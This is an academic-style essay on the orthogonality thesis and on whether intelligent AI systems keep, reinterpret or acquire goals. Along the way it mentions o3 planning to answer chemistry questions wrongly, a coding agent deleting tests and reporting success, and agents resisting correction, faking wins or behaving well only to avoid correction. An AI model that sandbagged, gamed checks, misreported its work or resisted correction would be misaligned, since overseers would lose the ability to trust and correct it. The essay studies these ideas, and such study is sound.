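He began with agents that are possible in theory. A designer can turn any measurable goal into a reward signal for AIXI to pursue. Nobody can build AIXI, but an imaginary agent with unlimited resources could design a buildable agent with the same goal. Anyone who denies this must hold that, for some goals, no efficient agent could be designed, even by a rich and highly motivated society that spent a million years trying.

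AIXI is a weaker example than it seems because its final goal is always reward. Wyeth and Hutter's version accepts other utility functions, which removes much of this weakness.

Armstrong's second step concerns AI at the human level. Some designs have a separate utility function, which a programmer could replace without changing the planning. For those designs, he called the thesis "trivially true". Neural networks and human brains have no separate utility function, so he gave other arguments for them. People already have a vast range of final goals, and a digital copy of a person's brain would have that person's goals. People will also pursue much stranger goals instrumentally, for example when someone holds a gun to their head. A designer could build a similar threat into an AI. One part would count paperclips and threaten to erase the other part, whose only goal is survival, if production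 fell. The combined system would then work to make paperclips.

Armstrong's last step argues against the idea that goals converge above the human level of intelligence. If people could build an *oracle*, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world, they could connect it to a human-level AI whose goal is to make paperclips. That AI would ask the oracle which action leads to the most paperclips and then take it, so together they would act as a superintelligent paperclip maker. Armstrong argued that anyone who denies the thesis must therefore claim that nobody can build an oracle.

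Someone who expects intelligence to bring moral concern could accept that consequence and predict that the oracle would refuse to answer. Armstrong found this hard to believe, because every superintelligence must be able to predict the results of actions, and it would be odd if that ability disappeared whenever the goal changed. This is a good point about prediction, but skills can depend on the goal an animal had when it learned them, as with the mouse in the maze that chose its route badly after an experimenter changed its taste for cheese.

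### Whether the definition makes the thesis true

If intelligence is skill at finding means, its definition cannot rule out any end. The orthogonality thesis is therefore consistent, but it could still be false. Suppose a good cook is someone who is good at making whatever dish she sets out to make. This definition allows for a brilliant cook who only ever wants to make burnt toast. Such a cook may still be hard to find, because people become brilliant cooks by making many dishes, and she would have had no reason to learn to make anything else.

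Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an online article edited by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, separates a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. In the weak form, for every goal that is feasible to work towards, there is at least one possible agent that pursues it. In the strong form, creating such an agent involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself.

The article supports the strong form with a story about aliens who pay a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many, so an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake should be able to reason just as well. The strong form would be false if the agent could keep wanting paperclips only because of a blind spot that hid how pointless they are, because the blind spot would make it a worse planner than the people the aliens were paying. Arbital therefore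 presents the thesis as "empirically-true-in-practice, not true-by-definition".

The weak form is like the claim that an urn contains at least one ball of every colour. It doesn't specify how common each goal is among possible agents, or who will build one and whether they will check its goals first. Bostrom noted that a combination can be logically possible without being easy to build, and Armstrong thought that for designers the thesis was mainly a warning not to rely on intelligence to produce good goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is similarly cautious, writing that high intelligence "doesn't guarantee" any particular final goals.

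Many readers have taken the thesis to mean more than this. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* attributes this partly to the word "orthogonal", which people often understand as "uncorrelated". In one informal poll, 14 of 16 people chose the option that intelligence and goals have no relationship or only an extremely weak one. In another, with different wording, 10 of 13 chose options about what is theoretically possible. These polls are too small to show how common the confusion is, but they suggest that people's answers depend on how the question is worded.

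The weak thesis leaves open whether intelligence and goals are correlated in the AI that people actually build. The same essay suggests that they might be if safe goals are about as easy to build as any others, since most developers want their AI to be safe. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) grants that bizarre combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, but argues that competition favours agents whose goals involve becoming more intelligent and keeping options open. The agents that won would then care about intelligence itself, not human morality or paperclips.

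The thesis also doesn't require a stable goal. Armstrong wrote that he was trying to show only which combinations of goals and intelligence can exist, not how they change over time. The thesis could still be true even if an agent acquired a new final goal every time it became more intelligent.

### An argument with two meanings of intelligence

People who worry about AI often combine the orthogonality thesis with a claim about control. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the argument like this:

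1. People may well build superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, such as human extinction.

They accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The same mistake occurs in the argument that feathers are light, nothing light is dark, and therefore no feathers are dark.

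Müller and Cannon argue that the first premise needs *general intelligence*, the kind people have. A superhuman Go program is not a threat, because it deals only with the board. To become dangerous, it would have to recognize that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that people might interfere. They describe this as moving between frames. A foot soldier looks for the best way to follow an order, while a general has to decide which battles matter and may give one up to win the war.

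The second premise requires "intelligence" to mean *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal. Müller and Cannon find the premise hard to believe if it refers to general intelligence, because people can reflect on their goals and change them. A woman whose parents raised her to count grains of sand could decide that counting them was a waste of her life. An intellect that greatly exceeded humans in nearly every field should also be able to reconsider its goals.

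Müller and Cannon then ask whether both premises could refer to instrumental intelligence. In their example, a much-improved Go program works out that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, but it supposedly cannot come to think that some things are more important than winning at Go. They see no principled reason for its thinking to stop there.

The example of the general supports their argument less than it seems to. She gives up the battle because she still wants to win the war, so she changes an instrumental goal and keeps the more basic one. An AI could likewise shift its attention from the board to the power supply without questioning whether to win.

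Müller and Cannon consider two ways to repair the argument. The first assumes that no goal is better than any other, so reflection could not reveal a better one. They reply that defenders of the argument have neither stated nor justified this assumption. The second assumes that an AI could recognize what is right but lack the motivation to do it. They object that an AI without motivation might not be dangerous. But an AI that lacks moral motivation may still have other motivations. The Go program could recognize that bribery is wrong and still be motivated to win.

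### Häggström's reply

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answered that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He could hardly think of any aspect of intelligence that would not serve some goal or other. Müller and Cannon had listed four ways in which reflection might fail to improve a superintelligent AI's behaviour, and he took them in turn:

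- **The AI might be unable to reflect on its goals.** He ruled this out, because a superintelligence can by definition do any kind of thinking that people can.
- **It might be able to reflect but not do so.** He expected it to think about its instrumental goals all the time. How often it would think about its final goals was an open question, and the answer might depend on its design.
- **It might reflect but never revise its goals.** He thought this was nearly right, because the AI would judge any new goal by its present one. It might still switch under pressure, for example if a stronger AI threatened to destroy every paperclip unless it did.
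- **It might revise its goals but not act on them.** He ruled this out too, because an AI's goal is whatever it acts to achieve.

Häggström also found two meanings in the claim that some thoughts are not "accessible" to the Go program. The program might be unable to consider a thought, or it might consider the thought and not conclude that it is true. A superintelligence can consider anything that people can. Failing to reach a conclusion is not always a defect, since greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to conclude that the moon is green cheese. For an AI that cares only about Go, he argued, "negative utility" means winning fewer games, so the claim that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal, is false from its point of view.

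This makes the reply more complicated than it needs to be. An AI can learn what people mean by "bad", just as it can learn what they mean by "offside", and agree that killing everyone is bad in that sense without caring that it is. Häggström gave this simpler answer himself when he discussed the Ten Commandments. The AI could recognise that its plan would break them and carry on, because its goal is to win at Go.

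He allowed that the reply would fail if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and knowing them would compel the agent to act on them. He called this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and was sceptical of it.

Häggström also admitted to some circularity. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked him why a superintelligent paperclip maker couldn't see that preserving ecosystems was a better goal. Häggström had answered that an AI that switched for this reason had never really had paperclips as its goal. That answer assumes that stable final goals are possible, which is part of what he was defending.

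Discussing the objection with critics online, Müller conceded that the argument might not need AI to be *definitely* out of human control, and that he and Cannon had no theory of how an agent judges its goals or whether one of them must stay fixed while it does so. They were also not claiming that AI poses no existential risk. But he maintained their main point, that instrumental intelligence comes in degrees and a system with enough of it to threaten humanity would also have enough to reflect on its goals. He did not accept AIXI as a counterexample, because it cannot reason about its goals. Critics replied that the orthogonality thesis is about what an agent wants and places no limit on what it can think about.

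We can use the critics' distinction to restate the argument with "intelligence" meaning the same thing throughout, namely skill at achieving goals in nearly every domain, including predicting what a moral philosopher would say. People may build an AI with far more of this skill than they have, and they may be unable to control it. Its skill doesn't guarantee that its final goals are compatible with human survival. It might therefore threaten humanity.

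This version does not equivocate, but its definition of intelligence alone cannot support its claim about final goals, because the definition does not rule out the Tall Order. The conclusion is also weak, since "doesn't guarantee" is compatible with any probability of good goals below 100%. Suppose the Tall Order has a 30% chance of being true, and the chance of disaster is 10% if it is false and zero if it is true. The overall chance of disaster is then 0.7 × 0.1, or 7%, but the orthogonality thesis does not provide either of the estimates used in this calculation.

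Häggström likewise concluded only that the risk is above zero, although for other reasons he estimated it at roughly 10% over the next hundred years. Assuming zero risk is optimistic even under the Tall Order, because if the true morality required maximizing pleasure, a moral AI might turn all available matter, including people, into whatever feels pleasure most efficiently.

### Whether intelligence includes judging goals

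Immanuel Kant held that greater rationality brings both better moral insight and a stronger motive to act on it. In a modern argument of this type, the philosopher Alan Gewirth reasoned that every agent needs freedom and well-being to act, so it must claim a right to them. It claims this right simply because it is an agent, so to be consistent it must grant the same right to every other agent.

The weak point is the move from needing something to claiming a right to it. A paperclip maker needs electricity and will try to get it, but doesn't have to believe anyone owes it electricity. If it makes no claim for itself, consistency doesn't require it to grant anything to others.

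*The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* opens with an objection from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that anyone who accepts the practical version of the thesis can't regard education as a way to make people morally better. But education can improve people who already have some concern for others. A child who learns that fish feel pain may stop tormenting them because she already dislikes causing pain. This is compatible with the thesis, and we can learn little from her case about a mind that starts without such concern.

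Heylighen (2026) argues from biology in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that intelligence can't work without values. An animal has no time to examine everything around it and then decide what matters. Evolution has given it tastes and fears that decide much of this in advance, so the animal spits out a bitter berry without estimating the chance of poison. A reasoner without such filters would have far too many possibilities to consider. A chess player with about 30 moves available at each of 60 turns, for example, would face 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, sequences.

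Chess also shows the limit of this argument. Chess programs don't examine 10⁸⁸ sequences either. They use rules of thumb about which moves look promising, and all those rules serve the single goal of winning. An agent in the wider world would need many more such rules, but it doesn't follow that any must involve concern for other people.

Heylighen argues separately that language models absorb values along with facts, because they learn from text by people who mostly share ordinary morality. He writes that if someone asked such a model to maximise paperclip production, the probability that it would propose human flesh as a raw material is zero. This claim is about one way of building AI and is compatible with the weak thesis. An estimate of zero is also too low, since the training text includes crime novels and war memoirs, and o3's plan to get chemistry questions wrong shows that a model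 trained on human writing can still plan steps its developers would not approve of. Heylighen adds that language models take their goals from users' prompts. If so, the same ability can serve a great many goals, which is close to what Bostrom meant.

Chang (2026), in *Architectural Wisdom*, calls the capacity to judge goals wisdom and reserves "intelligence" for the skill of pursuing them. In one of his examples, a coding agent told to clean up a repository deletes the tests that would have revealed mistakes, then reports success. Chang would add a separate layer to determine, before the system acts, how far ahead to count consequences, who is affected and whether anyone can undo the damage.

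Chang considers the objection that a sufficiently intelligent system would ask these questions anyway. He answers partly that the orthogonality thesis shows intelligence and wisdom are separate. That won't persuade his opponents, because anyone who thinks intelligence includes wisdom will already have rejected the thesis. The coding agent is not a clear case either. The user presumably wanted a working repository, so deleting the tests was a poor means to that goal, and Bostrom could call it a failure of intelligence. Chang grants that the boundary between intelligence and wisdom is not sharp.

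### Where the dispute is about more than words

A hypothetical machine can design power stations, win elections and write a first-rate essay on Kant, and it does all of this to make paperclips. Bostrom would call it intelligent, Chang would call it intelligent but unwise, and a Kantian might refuse to call it intelligent. All three could still agree about what it will do next, and, as Arbital points out, defining intelligence to exclude the machine doesn't make it less powerful.

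The disagreement becomes substantive when someone predicts that such a machine could not exist, or would stop making paperclips as it improved. Suppose developers trained a series of increasingly capable models to pursue the same odd goal and gave each time to reflect on it. If the strong form of the thesis is right, the more capable models should have no special difficulty keeping the goal. If the Tall Order is right, models beyond some level of ability should abandon it and agree on what to do instead. The developers would also need to vary the training data, because models trained on the same human writing might agree for that reason alone.

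A third possible result is that the more capable models change their goals but do not agree. Taylor (2024), in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, expects something like this. She rejects both the strong form of orthogonality and "diagonality", the idea that final goals converge on a single point as intelligence increases. She thinks more intelligence tends to change an agent's values without giving every agent the same ones.

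One of her reasons is that consistent preferences require intelligence. A man who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea will pay a penny for each swap, and after three swaps he will have his first drink back and be three pence poorer. A highly intelligent agent would probably notice this and change its preferences, while a simple agent may lack the computing power to make all its preferences consistent. Some sets of preferences therefore fit some levels of intelligence better than others.

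Another reason is that learning can discredit the concepts an agent uses to understand its goal. Suppose an AI wants to keep the four humours of the human body in balance and then learns modern medicine. It could aim for health, for certain amounts of blood and bile, or for nothing at all, and its old goal doesn't determine which. Taylor knows of no satisfactory general way to translate old goals into new concepts. She thinks even paperclips may seem a natural category only to agents of roughly human intelligence.

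She also argues that behaviour doesn't reveal where beliefs end and values begin. Standard decision theory tells an agent to choose the action a with the highest

Σ P(w) · U(a, w),

where P(w) is the probability of world w and U(a, w) is the utility of taking that action in it. Suppose a woman thinks rain and sunshine equally likely. Carrying an umbrella is worth 8 to her in rain and 4 in sunshine, and leaving it at home is worth 0 and 10. Carrying it has an expected utility of 6 and leaving it has 5, so she takes it. Her neighbour thinks rain twice as likely as sunshine but cares half as much about what happens in rain. For him, the totals are 4 and about 3.3, so he takes his umbrella too. Multiplying P by some factor in certain worlds and dividing U by the same factor there never changes the choice.

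Taylor infers that if beliefs change with intelligence, values probably do too. She rightly considers this one of her weaker arguments. The example shows only that an observer can't separate the woman's beliefs from her values by watching what she does with her umbrella. She could still have values distinct from her beliefs, and seeing a better forecast might not change them.

Taylor guesses that values lie only about three degrees from the diagonal, but adds that it is unclear what question this answers. The AI researcher Wei Dai replied that designers have as much reason as ever to care about an AI's goals, as long as superintelligences don't all end up with the same values. Häggström, following a suggestion from Armstrong, had already described a similar middle position in which reflection leads to one of several possible final goals, depending on where the AI starts.

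### Goals that do not go with every level of intelligence

The words "more or less" in Bostrom's thesis allow for exceptions that its defenders accept. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal. Armstrong excluded goals that would take five planets' worth of material to write down, or that an agent would need twenty years to check each time it consulted them. He also excluded goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as being much less efficient or impressing people who want it to be much less efficient.

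Armstrong thought an intelligent agent could have an impossible goal, such as disproving a basic law of logic from within logic. But a definition that measured intelligence by success at the agent's own goal would give every such agent zero, however capable it was. Calling one of these agents intelligent requires another measure, such as how well it predicts events or what it could achieve with a different goal. The orthogonality thesis therefore needs a measure of intelligence that does not depend on whether the agent achieves its goal.

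The wish to be stupid is different, because an intelligent agent could fulfil it. Bostrom observed that a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long, and Armstrong doubted that it could have become intelligent in the first place. But an agent that wanted to become stupid in fifty years could spend the first forty-nine becoming more intelligent, if that helped ensure the result.

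## Whether an intelligent system would keep its goals

The orthogonality thesis doesn't require a stable goal, but people who write about dangerous AI usually imagine a system that keeps the same goal, such as making paperclips, however much it learns.

The blogger nostalgebraist (2022), in *wrapper-minds are the enemy*, called such a system a *wrapper-mind*, because its goal sits around all its abilities and directs them from outside. He found that writing on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, tends to take several assumptions for granted together:

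- The system has a single final goal.
- Nothing that happens inside the system ever changes that goal.
- The goal controls everything else, including which skills the system uses and when.
- Learning improves the system's skills and its picture of the world but leaves the goal as it was.

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, show how easily a writer can move from a definition of intelligence to the assumption that an intelligent system will keep its goals. They use a definition much like Legg and Hutter's informal one and treat an advanced AI's goal system as a utility function over states of the world. They also discuss a proposal to give an AI the right goals before it improves itself beyond human control, which would achieve little if the goals changed afterwards. Their definition doesn't imply that the goals would stay the same. As they point out,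 skill at reaching goals gives no reason to predict that a machine will one day decide it has enough paperclips and want something else. But it also gives no reason to predict that the machine will keep its original goal.

A capable system may not need to be a wrapper-mind, one whose thinking all serves a single fixed goal. People became far more capable than other apes without this structure. In nostalgebraist's example, a child who loves spaceships at eight loves astronautical engineering at eighteen and the theory of spin glasses, a branch of physics, at thirty. The eight-year-old didn't have to approve the later interests in advance. As far as nostalgebraist could tell, most AI models aren't wrapper-minds either. He made an exception for Go programs that run inside a search procedure aimed at winning, but noted that they play well even without the search.

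### The case for keeping a goal

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the best-known argument that an intelligent system would keep its goals. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) defined an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. He then asked what such a system would do if it could rewrite its own software. A faster algorithm would help it for the rest of its existence, but a slight change to its goal would make it behave badly for just as long, judged by its current goal. For example, an agent that loved books might change its goal at an arsonist's suggestion and end up burning them. Omohundro therefore expected such systems to study themselves carefully and protect their utility functions.

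Bostrom called this *goal-content integrity* and thought it was in one sense more basic than survival, because a program that can copy itself loses little when one copy disappears, as long as the others have the same goal. He applied the argument only to final goals, since an intelligent agent changes its instrumental goals whenever it learns of a better way to achieve its final ones.

The encyclopaedia article *Instrumental convergence* gives the usual example. Someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He is a pacifist, and he knows that if he wanted to kill people he probably would, so he refuses.

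Omohundro and Bostrom both allowed exceptions to the claim that an intelligent system would keep its goals. An agent might adopt a taste for revenge so that others are afraid to harm it, or delete a part of its utility function that is unlikely ever to be useful enough to justify the storage it takes up. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro added that a very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products. In all these cases, the agent expects the change to serve its old goal. A penniless paperclip maker, for example, would take the marketer's money because it expects to make even fewer paperclips if it goes bankrupt.

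Gandhi also judges the pill by the values he has when someone offers it. The example explains why a person with a settled goal would turn down a change that he can foresee and refuse, but it doesn't explain how anyone comes to have a settled goal, or cover changes that happen without an offer. If Gandhi opened a book arguing that violence is sometimes right, then by the same reasoning he should close it in case it persuaded him, but many pacifists would keep reading because they want to know whether they are right.

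A defender could answer that such a reader's real final goal is to act rightly, and that pacifism is only his best guess at what is right. This may be true of some people. But if every change of mind reveals a deeper goal that was already there, nothing anyone does could count as changing a final goal.

### How an agent judges its future self

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out exactly what the argument needs. In their model, an agent chooses two things at each step: an ordinary action, and the utility function it will use at the next step. It can make any change at any time. It picks whatever gives the highest expected value of

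Σ γ^(k−t) · u(h_k),

where t is the present step, k runs over the present and all later steps, and h_k is everything that has happened up to step k. The factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later steps count for less. The formula leaves open which utility function u the agent uses to judge the future, and how it expects its future self to act. Everitt and colleagues compared three kinds of agent:

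- A **hedonistic** agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have by then.
- An **ignorant** agent judges the future by its present utility function, but predicts its actions as if changing itself would have no effect on them.
- A **realistic** agent also judges by its present utility function, and correctly predicts how its changed self would act.

Their example is an agent that plays chess by typing its moves. It discovers a bug that lets it instead type a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens. Suppose it has ten games left, wins 60% of them if it tries and 10% if it doesn't care about winning, and gives all ten equal weight. Its current utility function gives 1 for a win and 0 for anything else.

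| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of typing the command | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Types the command |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Keeps the goal |

The hedonistic agent favors changing its goal because it would then see all ten games as perfect. The ignorant agent expects the change to make no difference, because it assumes that it will go on trying to win. Only the realistic agent predicts that it would lose nine games out of ten and counts those losses against the change, because it judges them by its current goal of winning.

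Everitt and colleagues proved that these results hold in general. Setting its utility to the maximum is always optimal for a hedonistic agent. In the worst case, the agent then cares only about surviving to enjoy it. An ignorant agent may damage itself by accident. A realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy may modify itself, but its later versions will still choose the actions that are best by the original utility function. Bill Hibbard had reached a similar conclusion in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) for an agent that changes itself only when it expects a definite gain. The newer proof doesn't need that restriction, so it also covers agents that break ties at random.

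Gandhi is a realistic agent, and so is the system Omohundro had in mind. More intelligence should help an ignorant agent become realistic, since its mistake is a bad prediction. It wouldn't help a hedonistic agent in the same way. Everitt and colleagues note that their result for hedonistic agents still holds if the agent predicts its future actions correctly. Such an agent knows that it will lose at chess and that it won't mind. It judges future outcomes by the goals it will have then, rather than by its current goals as a realistic agent does, and better prediction wouldn't change that.

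The theorem gives a precise condition under which an agent will keep its goals, but it doesn't show that intelligent systems will meet that condition. It also doesn't stop the realistic agent from cheating in other ways, such as by altering the chess program to report wins that never happened.

Keeping a goal can also cause problems for the designers. If they specified the wrong utility function, a realistic agent will resist correction. If they intended the function to change as the agent learned what people want, the agent will have a reason to stop learning. Designers could instead keep the utility function fixed and let only the agent's beliefs change. For example, a personal shopper whose goal is to buy what the client likes will be glad to hear that the client hates green, while one whose goal is to buy green coats will not. Both shoppers have a stable goal, but the first has to learn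 nearly everything about what that goal requires.

### Goals that start out unstable

Defenders of the fixed-goal picture reply that unstable goals tend to become stable once a system is able to make them so, and that systems which do this have more influence on the future than systems which don't. Suppose a machine wants as many paperclips as possible on odd days and as many staples as possible on even days, and each day it melts down what it made the day before. After 30 days it has at most one day's output. If it instead made 50 of each every day, it would have 1,500 paperclips and 1,500 staples, which is better by both standards. Or, on the first day, it could remove its desire for staples and go on to make 3,000 paperclips. On any given day the machine would gain by ending the alternation, although which goal it would prefer to keep depends on the day.

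This is a better argument than the one about the pill, because the machine has no stable goal at the start. But it works only if, on odd days, the machine cares how many paperclips exist after midnight and judges the even days by its odd-day standard, as a realistic agent would. If it wanted only to spend today making paperclips, it would have no reason to interfere with tomorrow. People have wishes of both sorts. A man who gambles at night may give his bank card to a friend in the morning. A woman who expects to prefer jazz to punk by the age of fifty doesn't usually try to prevent it, because she wants to hear music she enjoys at the time.

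*In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* argues that the way developers train AI pushes it toward a fixed goal. If they train a delivery robot in one town where all the customers have red doors, it may learn to head for red doors. In a second town that rule fails, and training corrects it. The more varied the towns, the fewer such shortcuts survive, until the robot can succeed everywhere only by aiming at what the training rewards. It concedes that the process may stop before that point, as it did with humans.

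Critics replied that the robot could want something else and deliver parcels only to avoid correction, in which case it would behave in training just like a robot that wanted to deliver them. It could also handle a new town by inventing a few rules of thumb and adding them to the ones it has, without having any single overall goal. The argument also comes close to assuming its conclusion if a set of towns counts as varied enough only when no other kind of robot can succeed in it. The argument supports only a tendency, since a robot that has to cope with unfamiliar places needs some way of producing new rules that still get parcels delivered.

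Even a system whose goals keep changing may seek power, because resources and freedom from interference will help it pursue whatever goal it has next. This weakens the hope that changeable goals would make AI safe. Very rapid change would remove some of the incentive, because a factory that opens next year would not serve a goal that lasts only a week.

A goal can change without responding to reasons. In a comment on nostalgebraist's post, Donald Hobson imagined a paperclip maximiser that switches to staples if it ever sees a walrus wearing a hat. Its goal isn't fixed, but nobody could talk it out of turning the world into paperclips. Nostalgebraist hoped for an AI that is morally uncertain and open to persuasion, as he is, and such systems would be a small fraction of those whose goals can change.

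### Values that grow with experience

Another commenter on the post, the AI researcher Quintin Pope, suggested that if a person did maximise a utility function, the function would reflect a negotiated balance among many values. On this view, a learning system acquires separate values through training, each reinforced in situations where it was useful, rather than starting with one goal and protecting it. A person may therefore be guided by loyalty among friends and by fairness when marking exams.

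Sooner or later the system meets a situation that none of its values covers. Suppose a woman who believes in being kind and not stealing has to choose between two charities, one that trains guide dogs and one that prevents malaria. Her values don't help much, so she considers a new principle of doing whatever produces the most happiness. This gives her an answer about the charities, but it also implies that she should steal from a rich neighbour to pay for mosquito nets, which conflicts with her older values. She may then restrict the principle to charitable giving, amend it or drop it. If she keeps some form of it, she has a value she didn't have before, though her older values influenced what she adopted.

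On this account, contrary to the argument for goal preservation, a system's values can give it a reason to adopt a new value when the existing ones give no guidance without it. The system has reason to resist only changes that would override its existing values. This fits how people form moral views better than the picture of a single protected goal does. But it doesn't show that the values would keep changing forever. As the system adjusts them to one another, they might settle into a lasting balance, and the system would then act much as if it had a stable goal.

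A defender of fixed goals can also always redescribe the whole history as the pursuit of one complicated goal, which includes rules for when to want what. Everitt and colleagues point out that, for an agent that can't modify itself, any policy maximises some utility function, such as one that assigns the highest utility to doing what the policy prescribes. But by that standard even an agent that always presses the red button has a fixed goal. The redescription doesn't predict that the woman will refuse to think about charities, whereas the argument from Gandhi's pill does predict that he will refuse the pill.

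### When the goal's terms disappear

An agent could be determined to keep its goal but no longer know what the goal refers to. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) gave the example of an agent that learns classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which its designers define by the movement of atoms. The agent then replaces its classical model with a quantum one. If the new model doesn't include atoms, the agent's utility function has nothing to apply to. An AI with the goal of balancing the four humours would have a similar problem if it learned modern medicine, which doesn't include humours. De Blanc called this problem an *ontological crisis*, an ontology being the set of things that a model treats as real.

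He proposed a way to translate the goal and tried it on a very small case. An agent believes that it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Then it discovers that there are five squares. De Blanc looked for a translation between the two models that would let the agent convert a state from one to the other, predict the effect of a step there, convert the result back and be as nearly right as possible. A computer search made ten attempts, and the best one matched the squares like this:

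| Square in the new model | Matching square in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The agent's goal is therefore still to stand at the right-hand end, which is what most people would expect. But this goal was easy to translate because the agent can detect when it has reached the end. Had its goal been to stand on the second square, the same table would give full value to the new second square and about half to the third. The old goal did not distinguish between those two squares, so it gives no basis for deciding whether half is correct.

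De Blanc called his method ad hoc and noted that it would take too much computation for large models. He saw that designers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, as with AIXI's reward. The possible readings stay the same when the model changes. He thought this unsatisfactory because designers care about the world, and an agent with such a goal might manipulate those readings.

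The crisis casts doubt on the claim that learning leaves a goal unchanged. An agent that wants to protect its goal from every change would have to either keep using a model it knows is wrong or choose a way to translate the goal into a new model. Several translations may fit the old goal equally well, so by choosing one the agent decides part of what it will want from then on.

### Language models that reason about their goals

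Today's language models have no separate utility function to protect or translate. Their developers train them to be helpful and honest, and users give them tasks in words. In *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*, Herd (2025) considers what might happen when such a model becomes capable enough to work on long projects.

His imaginary model is comparing reviews of a product. After sorting the real reviews from the fake ones, it traces the reason for doing so to its aim of judging how good the product is, and then to the user's request. It may stop there and hand over the results. But the habit of checking each step against a larger purpose, which makes it good at long tasks, could also lead it to ask why it follows users' requests. Its training has given it no clear answer. It might conclude that its goal is to follow instructions, that being helpful means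 acting on any earlier text in its input, whether or not a human wrote it, or that preventing harm matters most and requires forcing people to be safe.

Omohundro expected intelligent systems to clarify their goals before protecting them. Herd worries that the goals may change during that clarification. He compares current language models to a liquid because they take on whatever goal a user supplies. A model that noticed its goals competing for the same time and resources might rank them and try to bind its future self to the ranking, which would make it more like a solid. The order matters because a model that reinterpreted its goals first would then preserve the new version.

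One objection is that being able to reason about a goal doesn't mean being able to drop it. People can ask why they get thirsty, and even decide that thirst is a nuisance, without becoming any less thirsty. Developers have put so much training into making models follow instructions that this tendency may be just as hard to argue away. Hunger strikers, however, still feel hungry but refuse food for a goal they reached by thinking, sometimes until they die. A model could likewise keep its trained tendencies and still act against them to pursue a goal it had put into words.

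By September 2025 Herd had found no experiment that directly tested how reasoning about goals affects them. The closest was a 2024 study by Lucassen and colleagues, which examined whether GPT-4-generation models moved sensibly from a subgoal back to the goal above it. There were also anecdotes about long conversations in which GPT-4o claimed to be conscious and to want to survive. These are weak evidence of a changed goal, because a model can write that it wants to survive without acting to survive. In a session Herd ran, Claude Opus 4.1 came up with the idea of stopping its future self from reinterpreting its goals. The model had probably read arguments like Omohundro's in training, so it may have been repeating the idea instead of finding its own reason for it.

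## Whether greater capability requires goals

A system can protect or reinterpret its goals only if it has some. A short argument seems to show that any sufficiently intelligent system will:

1. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals.
2. So a more intelligent system is better at achieving goals.
3. So a more intelligent system pursues goals more strongly.

The second line follows from the first, but the third doesn't follow from the second. A locksmith who gets better at opening locks could get into more houses, but her new skill doesn't make her want to. Being better at achieving goals means only that she would succeed more often if she tried.

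Scoring well on an evaluator's measure doesn't show that something has a goal either. A motoring magazine could rank road atlases by how quickly drivers using them arrive, even though atlases have no goals.

Omohundro avoided this gap by defining an intelligent system as one that *tries* to accomplish a goal. Every intelligent system then has a goal, but only because the definition excludes systems without one. A machine that could design vaccines and forecast elections without trying to accomplish anything wouldn't count as intelligent. The definition doesn't show whether engineers could build such a machine.

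Other arguments for the same conclusion don't depend on a definition of intelligence. To succeed, they must show that a capable system has to have a goal of its own, not just that people could use it for any goal or that companies will probably build it to act by itself.

### Consistent preferences

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about choices between options, including gambles. It applies to any agent whose preferences meet four conditions:

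- **Completeness:** given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence:** if it prefers A to B, it still does when both come with the same chance of getting C instead.

By the theorem, such an agent chooses as if it had a utility function and always took the option with the highest expected utility. Suppose a woman prefers a week by the sea to a week in the mountains, and the mountains to a week at home. She is indifferent between the mountains for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of the sea and a 30% chance of home. If we assign the sea a utility of 1 and home a utility of 0, the mountains have a utility of 0.7. A fair coin toss between the sea and home has an expected utility of only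 0.5, so she will choose the mountains.

People often defend the conditions with a *money pump*, a series of trades that returns an agent to where it started but with less money. The man who paid a penny for each swap between tea, coffee and cocoa was caught in one, because his preferences broke the second condition. Arguments like this are called *coherence arguments*. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, says people have used them to predict that advanced AI will be goal-directed, by which she means "consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely". They argue that a very intelligent agent would notice that it was losing money for nothing and correct its preferences, and that it would then maximise expected utility and so pursue a goal.

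The AI researcher Rohin Shah objected to the final step. Take any behaviour at all, and let h be a complete history of what the agent observes and does. Then define

U(h) = 1 if the agent follows its policy throughout h, and 0 otherwise.

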